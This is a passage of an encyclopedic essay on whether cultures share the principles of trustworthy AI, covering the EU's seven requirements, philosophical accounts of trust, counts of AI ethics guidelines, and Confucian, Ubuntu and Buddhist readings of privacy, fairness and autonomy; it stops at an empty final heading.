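# Cross-cultural agreement on the principles of trustworthy AI

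## What the principles of trustworthy AI are and what agreement on them means

Trustworthy AI is artificial intelligence that meets a stated list of requirements, usually fairness, transparency, safety, privacy, accountability and human oversight. Governments, companies and international bodies have published many such lists since the late 2010s, and they look much alike. *Examples of international principles*, an appendix by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission, sets out the principles of the European Union, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), UNESCO, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa and several others. Every list there includes transparency except the one from a 2023 United States executive order. The lists differ mainly in what they add to the common principles. Japan adds fair competition, South Korea adds solidarity, and South Africa includes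 digital infrastructure and the training of skilled workers alongside privacy and safety.

Similar lists do not show whether people in different cultures hold the same principles. Two parliaments can both use the word "fairness" but define it differently, or agree on the definition but disagree about how much privacy or profit to give up for it.

### The seven requirements

The usual model for principles of trustworthy AI is European. *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2019) reports that an expert group appointed by the Commission published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and, after a consultation, delivered a revised text in March 2019. The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means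 that people can find out what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions.

| Requirement | What the expert group asks for | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions about a system and step in when it goes wrong. | A radiologist can overrule a program that reads X-rays. |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, withstands attack and has a fall-back plan. | A car's lane-keeping system sounds a warning and returns control to the driver when snow hides the road markings. |
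| Privacy and data governance | Whoever runs the system protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it. | The maker of a voice assistant lets owners delete their recordings. |
| Transparency | People know when they are dealing with an AI system and can get an explanation of its decisions. | A shop labels its chat service as a program. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system is free of unfair bias, and people of all abilities can use it. | A hiring filter gives a man and a woman with the same record the same rating. |
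| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers count society at large and the environment among those whom the system affects. | A firm picks a smaller model for a simple task because it uses less electricity. |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the system and its outcomes, before and after its release. | A welfare office names an official who hears appeals against a computer's decisions. |

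The University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems* lists three degrees of human oversight. A person can intervene in each decision (human in the loop), monitor the system as it runs (human on the loop), or decide whether and when to use it (human in command). The guidelines are voluntary, but recital 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act refers to them.

The list includes both properties of software, such as accuracy, and things only people and organisations can provide, such as accountability. Partly for that reason, philosophers have argued at length about whether AI should be called "trustworthy".

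### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Reliance is acting on a system's output or depending on the system to work, with or without trusting it. Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to something, based on positive expectations of it. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make trust in something warranted, whether or not anyone trusts it.

Many later writers start from the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his hours for their sake. Baier holds that trusting someone means depending on that person's good will, and so accepting "vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People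 can go on relying on others after they stop trusting them. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the local shelves may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, without trusting anybody. Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another *with* something valued. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, even out of kindness, has taken on more than the parents entrusted.

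The British philosopher Onora O'Neill starts from the party who wants to be worthy of trust. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls "more trust" a stupid aim, because the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. A better aim is to trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether a person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. One might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. The sensible answer to a pollster's "Do you trust teachers?" is therefore "To do what?", and the same applies to "Do you trust AI?"

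Behaviour is a better guide to trust than polls, but only when people can opt out. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observes that people who profess mistrust of water companies mostly go on drinking tap water, although they could boil it or buy bottles. When people have no alternative, their use of a system is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. For example, someone whose only local bank scores every applicant by computer has to rely on the score, whatever they think of it.

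People can trust someone who is untrustworthy or distrust someone who is trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification. Her patients' trust was probably sincere, but it was misplaced. Prejudiced listeners make the opposite error when they disbelieve an honest and competent speaker because of the speaker's race or sex.

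Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. All the accounts of trust that Ryan considers share three conditions: the truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it fails. AI can meet all three. The affective account, which is close to Baier's, also requires the other party to act from goodwill. The normative account instead requires it to act from a commitment and to be a fit subject of blame if it breaks that commitment. AI fails on both accounts because it cannot be moved by our dependence on it and cannot bear responsibility. The rational account requires only a well-founded prediction that the other party will perform. AI meets this requirement, but Ryan denies that such a prediction amounts to trust. For example, an employer who despises women may treat female staff correctly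 because he fears the courts. His staff can predict his conduct and rely on it, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy.

Ryan also has a practical worry that calling machines trustworthy lets the firms that build them shift the blame. Ryan proposes saying "reliable AI" instead and keeping "trustworthy" for organisations and the people in them. The paper is about narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task. General-purpose models now do many kinds of task, but that does not by itself give them goodwill or responsibility.

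The main reply, *Keep trusting!* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), concedes most of this. It grants that present systems have neither goodwill nor moral obligations, and asks what the phrase "trustworthy AI" is useful for. One of its examples is software that detects skin cancer. The software may match or beat doctors in tests yet do worse on dark skin, because its developers trained it on too few images of dark skin, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why it made a given error. The concept of reliability covers only part of what is wrong here. The paper therefore proposes a separate notion of trust for AI that shares three things with trust between people: a basis in reliability, an added ethical element, and a setting in which someone is at risk.

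A defender of Ryan could answer that "reliable and fair" would work just as well, and then the two sides would disagree mostly about a word. The worry about blame is about more than wording, but the expert group's seventh requirement partly addresses it by making people accountable for a system.

Kelp and Simion (2024) make a bolder reply in *Trustworthy AI*. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and hold that an AI system has obligations because it has functions, much as a heart ought to pump blood. The philosopher J. Adam Carter objected that YouTube's recommender might perfectly perform its function of keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, which doesn't imply that it would do the morally right thing. Their answer is consistent, but it makes their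 notion a poor substitute for the list of principles, because a program could be trustworthy at predicting loan defaults and still be grossly unfair.

The label "trustworthy AI" means that a system meets the seven requirements. It implies nothing about the system's motives, so someone who agrees with Ryan about trust can still ask whether people in Lagos and Lyon want AI to meet the same requirements.

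### Five things two cultures can agree on

People can agree on the word for a principle, its meaning, its priority over other principles, its application to a case, or the reason for holding it. They can agree on some of these and disagree on others, as the example of a bank's loan-scoring program shows. The program uses an applicant's income, job history, past repayments and postcode to calculate a score that predicts whether the applicant will repay. The bank lends to everyone who scores above a cut-off. Suppose banks in two countries use the same program, and lawmakers in both require it to be fair.

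So far the two countries agree on the **word**, which costs little. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, work with a standard table of eleven principles drawn from earlier guidelines. Its entry for "justice & fairness" takes in equality, equity, consistency, non-discrimination, diversity, plurality, accessibility, redress and several more. A bank could satisfy some of these and neglect the rest. (The same table has "trust" as a principle in its own right, next to the qualities that are supposed to earn it.)

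Differences in what a principle means can have measurable consequences. Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans. In the first group 80 would repay, and in the second, whose members earn less, 50 would. A bank whose program predicts repayment perfectly approves those 80 and 50. The result is fair if fairness means that applicants with the same prospects of repaying get the same answer, but unfair if it means that both groups get loans at the same rate, and a more accurate program would not help. To make the same 130 loans at equal rates, 65 to each group, the bank would have to refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not. Lawmakers in two countries could choose different meanings and both call them fairness.

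**Priority** is the weight a principle gets when it competes with others. It differs from endorsement, which is saying that a principle matters without having to give anything up for it. To check whether its score disadvantages an ethnic minority, the bank needs to know which applicants belong to that minority, and asking them takes away some of their privacy. One country's regulators may order the bank to collect the data, while the other's may forbid it. Citizens of both countries could still truthfully tell a pollster that fairness and privacy are very important.

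Suppose next that the two countries share a meaning and a ranking: a score is unfair if it marks people down for their ethnicity, and nothing outweighs that. They can still disagree about the principle's **application**. In one country, ethnic groups live in separate districts, so a postcode reveals ethnicity almost as well as a surname does, and the regulator bans postcodes from the score. In the other, the groups live side by side, the postcode reflects little beyond house prices, and the regulator allows it. The regulators apply the same principle but reach opposite rulings because the facts differ. In other cases, the source of the disagreement is less clear. Where relatives usually guarantee one another's debts, a brother's unpaid debt may look like fair evidence about an applicant, while elsewhere it looks like guilt by association. It is hard to say whether the two sides are applying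 one idea of fairness differently or have two ideas.

Finally, people may agree on a principle for different **reasons**. People in one country may want fair lending because a bank owes each individual equal respect, and people in the other because denying a group credit causes resentment and damages social harmony, or because their religion condemns taking advantage of the poor. Philosophers call agreement on the same principles from different moral or religious starting points an overlapping consensus. The difference in reasons may go unnoticed for years and then cause disagreement over a new proposal, such as raising the scores of people who do volunteer work. Someone who cares about harmony might welcome that, while someone who cares about equal respect might object that volunteering is none of the bank's business.

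These five kinds of agreement don't have to come in order. Two regulators can agree on a case without using the same word, for example if both ban the same feature of the same program, one citing fairness and the other a consumer protection law. Each kind of agreement also needs its own evidence. Comparing guidelines mostly reveals shared words, opinion surveys measure endorsement, and people's priorities show only when they have to choose between principles.

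### Why disagreement does not prove pluralism or relativism

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no single value underlies them all. Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. Both views come up when a study reports that cultures differ over AI, but the difference doesn't show that either view is true.

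Cultures can disagree about fairness even if one of them is right, just as nineteenth-century doctors disagreed about whether foul air or dirty water spread cholera, when the cause was dirty water. To conclude that fairness is relative, one needs a further premise, for instance that the absence of any truth beyond cultures best explains the disagreement. That is a serious argument, but its strength depends on the kind of disagreement. The dispute over postcodes would end if the two regulators exchanged maps. A dispute that survived full information and patient argument would support relativism more strongly, although one side might still be wrong. Agreement would not refute relativism either, since all cultures might happen to have the same standard.

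Pluralism, the view that there is more than one basic value, is distinct from disagreement between cultures. Two governments can both believe that only human welfare ultimately matters, and so not be pluralist, yet disagree about whether strict lending rules increase it. A person can also arrive at pluralism without looking at another culture. A loan officer who wants to check credit scores for ethnic bias, but also wants to leave ethnicity off the form, may conclude that fairness and privacy are separate values and that neither can be reduced to the other.

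Pluralism also allows judgements that relativism rules out. A pluralist can hold that privacy and fairness matter everywhere, that there are several reasonable ways to balance them, and that refusing people loans because of their ethnicity is wrong in every country, whatever people there believe. A relativist can also condemn the refusal, but only as wrong from a particular standpoint.

### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

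Most studies of cultural difference in AI ethics compare countries, for practical reasons. Survey firms recruit by country, researchers check their samples against national statistics, and laws and AI strategies are mostly national. A respondent's country of residence is also easy to record, while no register of cultures exists. Readers can easily miss that country is being used as a substitute for culture. Carroll and colleagues, for example, ask how preferences among AI principles change "depending on culture". They justify the question by citing differences between countries in approaches to AI ethics, and answer it with 829 participants from the United States, China, Germany and Australia, an average of about 207 per country.

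National averages don't show how much people within a country disagree. If 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in another put privacy before fairness, most survey researchers would call the twenty-point gap large. Yet two people picked at random from the same country would agree 52 per cent of the time, and two people from different countries 48 per cent of the time. A person's country is therefore a very weak guide to their own view, even though it indicates what the majority there thinks. Region, religion, class, age and language may all divide people more sharply than nationality does. Some cultures also cross borders. Tamil speakers, for example, live in India, Sri Lanka and Singapore.

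A difference between countries may also have causes other than culture. Germans answer questions about privacy after years under the EU's data-protection law, which may have taught them to care about privacy or let them stop worrying about it. Wealth, experience with AI, the record of local banks and the translation of the questionnaire can also affect answers. Comparing migrants with the people around them could help separate these influences. If people who move from Germany to Australia soon answer as Australians do, the laws and institutions around them probably matter more than the values they grew up with. For some purposes, the country is the right unit anyway. A legislator setting national rules on loan scoring needs to know what the country's people want, whatever cultures they belong to.

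## The view that the principles are shared worldwide

People who believe that the whole world shares the principles of trustworthy AI point to the similar demands made by very different organizations. In the late 2010s, a Finnish bank, an Indian government think tank, a Japanese society of AI researchers, the British House of Lords, the government of Dubai and an international federation of trade unions all published their views on how people should build and use AI. These bodies came from countries with different laws, religions and economies, had different interests, and had not been appointed to a common committee. Yet documents like theirs repeatedly contain the same demands: AI should be transparent, fair and safe, it should respect privacy, and someone should answer for its mistakes.

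If people in different countries independently arrive at similar principles for AI, the argument goes, the best explanation is that people everywhere have similar interests. Hardly anyone wants a computer to refuse them a loan because of their ancestry, or wants a hacker to read their medical records. On this view, differences in wording matter little. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021), which draws on lists from Europe, North America, Japan and China, grants that names and definitions vary but holds that "the basic idea is the same".

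The argument needs two facts: the lists have to match, and their authors have to have arrived at them more or less separately.

### How researchers counted the principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the first large counts of the principles in AI guidelines. They searched four web pages that collect links to guidelines, searched Google for six English phrases such as "AI principles", and followed references from one document to the next. By 23 April 2019 they had 84 documents. One researcher read the texts and gave every relevant passage a short code. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers grouped these under eleven headings. For instance, passages about explaining decisions and passages about disclosing information both went under "transparency".

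No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Each of these five appeared in more than half the documents, and Jobin and colleagues describe a "global convergence" around them. The other six headings were beneficence, or doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

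Jobin and colleagues found substantive differences in how the guidelines interpret a principle, why they consider it important, which issues and people they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. Under transparency, some documents recommend that developers publish source code, while others recommend that they disclose a system's limitations or who is responsible for it. It was also unclear which principle should take priority when two conflict. The count is therefore evidence for only one of the five kinds of agreement in the loan-scoring example, agreement on the word.

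Jessica Fjeld of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center was also collecting such documents. In the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalls hearing about a new set of principles every other day in early 2018, and recognising a recurring vocabulary without knowing how similar the documents were. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97 per cent, transparency and explainability in 94, safety and security in 81, professional responsibility in 78, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69 per cent each. These figures are higher than those of Jobin and colleagues, perhaps because their study also counted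 texts on single fields, such as radiology and self-driving cars, whose authors had less reason to cover everything.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mainly in Brazil, later reviewed a much larger sample of 200 documents from 37 countries on six continents. The team thought earlier reviewers had relied too much on well-known texts. Transparency appeared in 82.5 per cent of the documents, safety and reliability in 78 per cent, and justice in 75.5 per cent. The documents date from 2014 to 2022, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, so the sample leaves out what governments and firms wrote after general-purpose chatbots came into wide use.

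*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such reviews from 2018 to 2024. The principles that recur most often largely match the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. The main exception is professional responsibility, which is common in the reviews but not one of the seven.

Some of this uniformity comes from how the documents are counted. Reviewers choose the headings, and a broad heading covers more documents than a narrow one. In Jobin and colleagues' scheme, "justice and fairness" is as broad as in Carroll and colleagues' table, whereas "dignity" covers only dignity. A guideline that recommends a complaints procedure and one that recommends a more diverse workforce can therefore both count towards justice, even though they recommend different things.

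Some reviewers also chose headings before they began reading. Corrêa and colleagues started with a list of principles from earlier reviews and refined it later, so it is not very surprising that their results resemble those reviews. Attard-Frost, Ríos and Walters, whose review is one of the ten that Papademas and colleagues compared, fixed their four principles in advance.

Broad and borrowed headings can't explain the whole result, however. Jobin and colleagues' privacy heading is narrow, covering only privacy and personal or private information, yet it appeared in 47 of the 84 documents.

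### The Linking AI Principles project

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), researchers in Beijing, tried to make the matching less dependent on human judgement. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, they collected 27 sets of principles and chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and collaboration. They then found related words using word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. For the keyword "fairness", for example, they added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". They counted a document as covering a topic if it used any of the topic's words even once.

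This test is easy to pass, since a single complaint about unfair competition could count as covering fairness in a company's document. Zeng and colleagues also point out that one word can belong to different topics. For example, "race" means rivalry between nations in one document and ethnicity in another. They found that the longer word lists significantly increased the number of topics covered, but even with them only one of the 27 documents covered all ten. They concluded that the documents have different emphases, that none is complete, and that people should combine them rather than adopt any single one.

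The collection has since grown to more than 100 documents. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) sees a "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity" in these documents and identifies ten recurring themes, including fairness, privacy, human well-being, sustainability and dignity. Younas compares AI ethics to a mosaic in which each culture contributes a distinct tile to one picture. In Younas's view, cultures create some of these shared values by meeting and arguing.

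The evidence that this convergence is deep is weak. Younas gives no counts, and the themes come from an interpretive reading of the project's keywords. Zeng and colleagues, who founded the project, chose those keywords to establish what the documents have in common, so common themes among the keywords mostly reflect that choice. Showing that the convergence is deep would require comparing what the themes mean in each document, or what the documents' authors would give up for them.

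### Whose documents the reviews contain

Of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together more than a third. Four came from Japan, and none came from China or any African or South American country. The researchers read English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and they acknowledge that their search may have favoured English texts.

Corrêa and colleagues tried to correct this and partly succeeded. In the sample of *Worldwide AI Ethics*, 13 of the 37 countries account for 77 per cent of the documents. The United States alone accounts for 29 per cent, a larger share than in the earlier review. China accounts for 5.5 per cent, about a fifth of the US share, though it has about four times as many people. Reviews of single fields can be as lopsided. *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, a 2024 study of AI guidelines in healthcare, included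 eight documents, two from intergovernmental organisations and six from high-income countries.

Language also affects which of a country's documents are counted. Corrêa and colleagues could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so they counted a guideline in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese only if someone had translated it. Governments and firms tend to translate the documents they want foreigners to read, and those probably use the international vocabulary. A ministry's instructions to local hospitals might look quite different.

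Defenders of convergence can reply that the samples include India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have different cultures, and that the leading principles stayed much the same when the sample grew from 84 documents to 200. These points make it unlikely that the common vocabulary is purely Western, but they don't show what people would write in the many countries that supplied few documents or none.

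Within each country, too, the documents come from a narrow group. Companies issued 19 of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, and government agencies issued 18. Most of the others came from universities, intergovernmental organisations, professional associations, non-profit organisations and business alliances. One came from a federation of trade unions and one from a political party. People outside these groups might agree with the principles, but a count of documents is no evidence that they do.

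Some organizations that publish AI principles also have a motive to sound agreeable. Critics have accused companies of publishing ethical principles to head off regulation. This makes the principles weaker evidence of what companies value, but they are still some evidence of what customers and regulators approve of, because a firm that only wants approval will choose words it expects them to like. Firms in many countries have chosen "fairness" and "transparency", which suggests that these words are widely endorsed.

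### Whether the lists are independent

Agreement among AI guidelines is less convincing evidence that the principles are shared worldwide because the guidelines' writers have exchanged ideas a good deal. Jobin and colleagues found 17 of their 84 documents by following references in documents they already had. One of the 84, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), compared six earlier documents, took four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability. Effy Vayena co-wrote both *AI4People* and the review by Jobin and colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues took part of their sample from the Linking AI Principles collection.

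A formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this could matter. If the average correlation between any two of *n* documents is *r*, the documents carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With no correlation, 84 documents count as 84. If *r* is 0.1, a weak correlation, they count as 84 / 9.3, or about nine. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but even modest borrowing would leave far fewer separate witnesses than the totals suggest. The same problem affects the ten reviews that Papademas and colleagues compare, since the reviewers often counted the same documents.

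Younas accepts that many frameworks refer to or echo one another, but counts this in favour of convergence, seeing it as an exchange between cultures that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has encouraged. This argument is less convincing if ideas travel mostly in one direction, as some evidence suggests. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a 2022 study of Chinese academic papers, found 110 that referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of these cited EU guidelines, and 26 per cent cited Chinese government guidelines. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics appeared in 37 papers, and the most popular Chinese government text in 21. Some ideas have travelled the other way, since the United Nations framework drew on the Beijing AI Principles and on the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

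Even one-sided copying is compatible with real agreement. The Australian colonies introduced the modern secret ballot in the 1850s and other countries copied it. Brazilians who value it today do not value it less because it came from abroad. But copying removes the argument's main support, because the lists' similarity would be evidence that different cultures reach the same principles on their own only if the lists were independent. Copying shows only that the borrowers were willing to adopt the principles. They may have found the principles right, wanted to please trading partners, or adopted them because a list without legal force did not bind them.

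### Principles that a count leaves out

Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, object to using frequency at all to identify "core" principles. Reviewers usually count a principle as core if most documents include it. Rudschies and colleagues note that four well-known reviews, including those by Jobin and by Fjeld and their colleagues, produced different cores this way, with only justice and fairness in all four. They also argue that a principle can appear in too few documents to count as core because one group of authors avoids it, which makes it contested but not unimportant.

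To test this, they analysed 40 English-language guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and sorted them by author: 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies. The table gives the number of guidelines that included each principle.

| Principle | Public bodies (of 14) | Experts (of 14) | Companies (of 12) | All (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 | 35 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 | 33 |
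| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 | 30 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Dignity | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

Most public bodies and most experts included freedom, but no company did, so it appeared in 19 of the 40 guidelines, less than half. This result depends on how many companies are in the sample. With nine companies instead of twelve, freedom would have appeared in 19 of 37 guidelines, and a reviewer could have called it a shared principle. Rudschies and colleagues add that companies tend to list principles for which laws or technical fixes already exist, such as privacy and security. They suspect that self-interest is part of the reason, and they want the groups to debate the contested principles openly instead of dropping them.

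Defenders of convergence can argue that a guideline may omit a principle without rejecting it. Five of the companies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom. But if a single mention counts as agreement and an omission never counts as disagreement, the method can hardly produce evidence against convergence. A better test would be to look for guidelines that argue against a principle. Jobin and colleagues found some open contradictions. For example, one document warns against trusting AI too much while others aim to increase trust, and guidelines differ on whether a machine could ever be accountable in the way a person is. None of the contradictions they describe involves a guideline that opposes fairness or privacy as such, which supports convergence more than the high counts do.

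Defenders can also make the smaller claim that there is a common core of principles, without claiming that it covers all of AI ethics. Rudschies and colleagues found that public bodies and experts included every principle in the companies' guidelines about as often as the companies did. The companies' lists are mostly shorter versions of the others. Rudschies and colleagues concede that looking for consensus is worthwhile, but warn that it usually yields the lowest common denominator.

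Finally, the differences in the table are between kinds of institution. They are not evidence that cultures disagree, since a bank and a ministry in the same city could differ in the same way, but they do complicate comparisons between countries. If most of the American documents in a sample come from companies and most of the French ones from public agencies, freedom will look like a French value. A fair test of culture would compare the same kind of institution across countries, such as the guidelines of banks in China, Brazil and the United States.

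## The view that cultures understand the principles differently

Counting the guidelines that mention "privacy" can show that the word is common, but not what readers in different cultures take it to mean. Many philosophers think the meanings differ. They argue that the standard list of principles expresses one moral outlook, which starts from the individual as a holder of rights against everyone else. People from other traditions may start from family roles, the community or the causes of suffering.

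Most of the seven European requirements, including privacy, transparency and accountability, concern what others owe an individual. Societal and environmental well-being is an exception, but guidelines mention collective goods less often. Solidarity was the least mentioned principle in the count by Jobin and colleagues.

Rules that focus on individuals can miss harms. If a man agrees to a genealogy website's terms and sends it his DNA, the website can estimate his sister's risk of some inherited diseases, even though she has agreed to nothing. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) gives three reasons why people cannot fully exercise data rights alone: data about one person affects others, researchers gain knowledge by pooling many people's data, and the use of data often reinforces existing inequalities. The same website could respect privacy in a country where people understand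 it as control over one's own data, but violate it in a country where people understand it as a duty to everyone the data affects.

Other principles may vary in the same way. Younas suggests that people may base fairness on equal rights, social harmony or, in Islamic law, divine justice, and that transparency can mean open procedures in some places and honesty within a relationship in others. The philosophers Pak-Hang Wong and Soraj Hongladarom and the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi have developed fuller alternatives from Confucian, Buddhist and African thought.

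### Confucian roles and harmony

Confucians hold that human beings become persons through their relationships, as Wong (2011) explains in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood*. They name five basic relationships: parent and child, siblings, husband and wife, ruler and minister, and friends. Each comes with duties, and people who neglect them fall short as persons. Confucians consider a parent a mere beast, for example, if the parent gives a child no love or guidance.

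The ideal for all these relationships is harmony, which is different from agreement. Confucian texts compare it to a good soup, in which the ingredients stay distinct and none overpowers the rest. People reach harmony by adjusting to one another as circumstances change, so no single value always comes first. Wong would therefore judge a technology partly by whether it helps people fulfil their roles. One of Wong's examples is a robot that lets a distant grandparent be present with the family.

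A story from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, suggests what this means for **autonomy**. A student called Zilu asked whether to act at once on what he had learned, and Confucius told him to think of his father and elder brothers first. When another student, Ranyou, asked the same question, Confucius told him to go ahead. Confucius explained that Ranyou was timid and needed encouragement, while Zilu had too much energy and needed restraint. He wants Zilu to consider his family, but he does not require every student to get his family's approval. He wants each student to become a better judge of what to do.

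The story also complicates **fairness**. A program that gave two users opposite answers to the same question would fail a consistency test, yet each student in the story got the advice he needed. However, fairness based on roles may favour whoever defines the roles. If the custom is for daughters to nurse their parents and sons to earn, a careers program could steer women away from well-paid work in the name of helping them fulfil their duties. Wong's idea of harmony offers some protection because it rules out one party dominating another, but people can disagree about what counts as domination.

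On **privacy**, Wong observes that Confucians do not sharply separate private from public life. Friends and relatives help make people who they are, and habits formed at home carry over into public conduct. One could infer that disclosure should depend on the relationship. For example, a daughter may have good reason to see her father's blood-pressure readings, while his employer has none. This idea need not be uniquely Asian. At a 2023 conference at Hong Kong Baptist University, Benedict Chan connected Confucian ideas with a theory that explains privacy through intimacy, and challenged the supposed difference between East and West.

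### Ubuntu and relational personhood

Ubuntu is a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi contrasts it with the Western view that reason makes someone a person. AI development has depended on that Western view, according to Mhlambi's abstract in The Living Library's *From Rationality to Relationality*. Wright (2020) explains in *Research summary* that Mhlambi wants to replace it with a view based on relationships between people.

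How a culture understands personhood affects which harms of AI seem most serious. Suppose a welfare office replaces its caseworkers with a program that wrongly stops a mother's payments. Someone who thinks of her as an individual would say that she has lost money and deserves an explanation and an appeal. Someone who thinks in terms of Ubuntu would add that her neighbours now have to feed her children, and that she no longer has a caseworker who knows her. The Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) describes a paper in which Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decisions are essentially violations of relational personhood.

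Ubuntu thinkers keep the principle of **autonomy** but explain it differently. According to *The Ubuntu Way*, an article on AI in health research, Western research ethics treats people as able to make rational choices independently of others, whereas in Africa respect for persons has often rested on their membership in a community. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Mhlambi and Tiribelli, 2023) argues that the usual principle of autonomy overlooks many ways people can lose it, and proposes "relational autonomy" instead. For example, a patient may sign a consent form freely and still have little choice if the only clinic is a day's travel away and nobody can look after her children.

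For **privacy**, the University of Cape Town proposes "relational integrity", which requires more than each person's separate permission. If researchers collect health records in a village, remove the names and report that a third of the adults have HIV, employers in the nearest town may turn away everyone from the village, including people who refused to take part. Asking the whole village for permission would address this harm. But some accounts of Ubuntu also favour openness within the group over individual privacy, which could endanger a gay teenager or a wife who is saving money to leave a violent husband.

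Mhlambi's concerns about **fairness** are both historical and procedural. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?* (2021), Mhlambi warns that AI systems will keep reproducing old inequalities if their makers ignore them. South Africa's Natives Land Act of 1913, for instance, barred black people from buying land in most of the country. A credit score that rewards inherited property could predict repayment accurately and still perpetuate that exclusion. In the Center's *Q&A* (2020), Mhlambi accepts that seeking fairness and consensus will often make AI slow to build. *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* raises fairness between countries, warning that low access to AI could leave sub-Saharan Africa excluded.

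Mhlambi and Wong have much in common, and both discuss social harmony. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethical Implications of AI and Ubuntu as an Intervention* (2019), Mhlambi says people create it through cooperation. Wong acknowledges that other traditions also see the person as relational, but thinks Confucians stand out for the weight they put on family and social roles.

### Buddhist ethics and existing norms

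Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, proposed at the Hong Kong conference that AI ethics should begin with the norms of a particular society instead of general principles. A norm qualifies only if it works and people broadly accept it because following it leads to good results. Hongladarom considers this approach largely consistent with Buddhism.

In *A Buddhist Theory of Privacy* (2016), Hongladarom argues that **privacy** does not have to belong to a permanent self, which most Buddhists deny exists. People talk about selves for everyday purposes, and they have good practical reasons to protect one another from intrusion. A clerk who reads a neighbour's medical file out of spite does wrong whether or not the neighbour has a permanent self.

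A Buddhist account of **autonomy** would also involve more than consent. Buddhists traditionally trace suffering to craving, so they could object to an app that keeps people scrolling compulsively even if every user accepted the terms. For **fairness**, Hongladarom's approach suggests considering how a program affects people. Treating every ethnic group alike would not excuse a lender's program that drives families into debts they cannot repay.

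Starting from accepted norms is risky because most people in a society can be content with a norm that hurts a minority. Hongladarom's requirement of good results reduces this risk only if the minority's suffering counts among the results. A Buddhist has reason to count it, since Buddhism teaches compassion for everyone. But that is a general principle, so starting from accepted norms still seems to require some general principle.

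### A grave diagnosis

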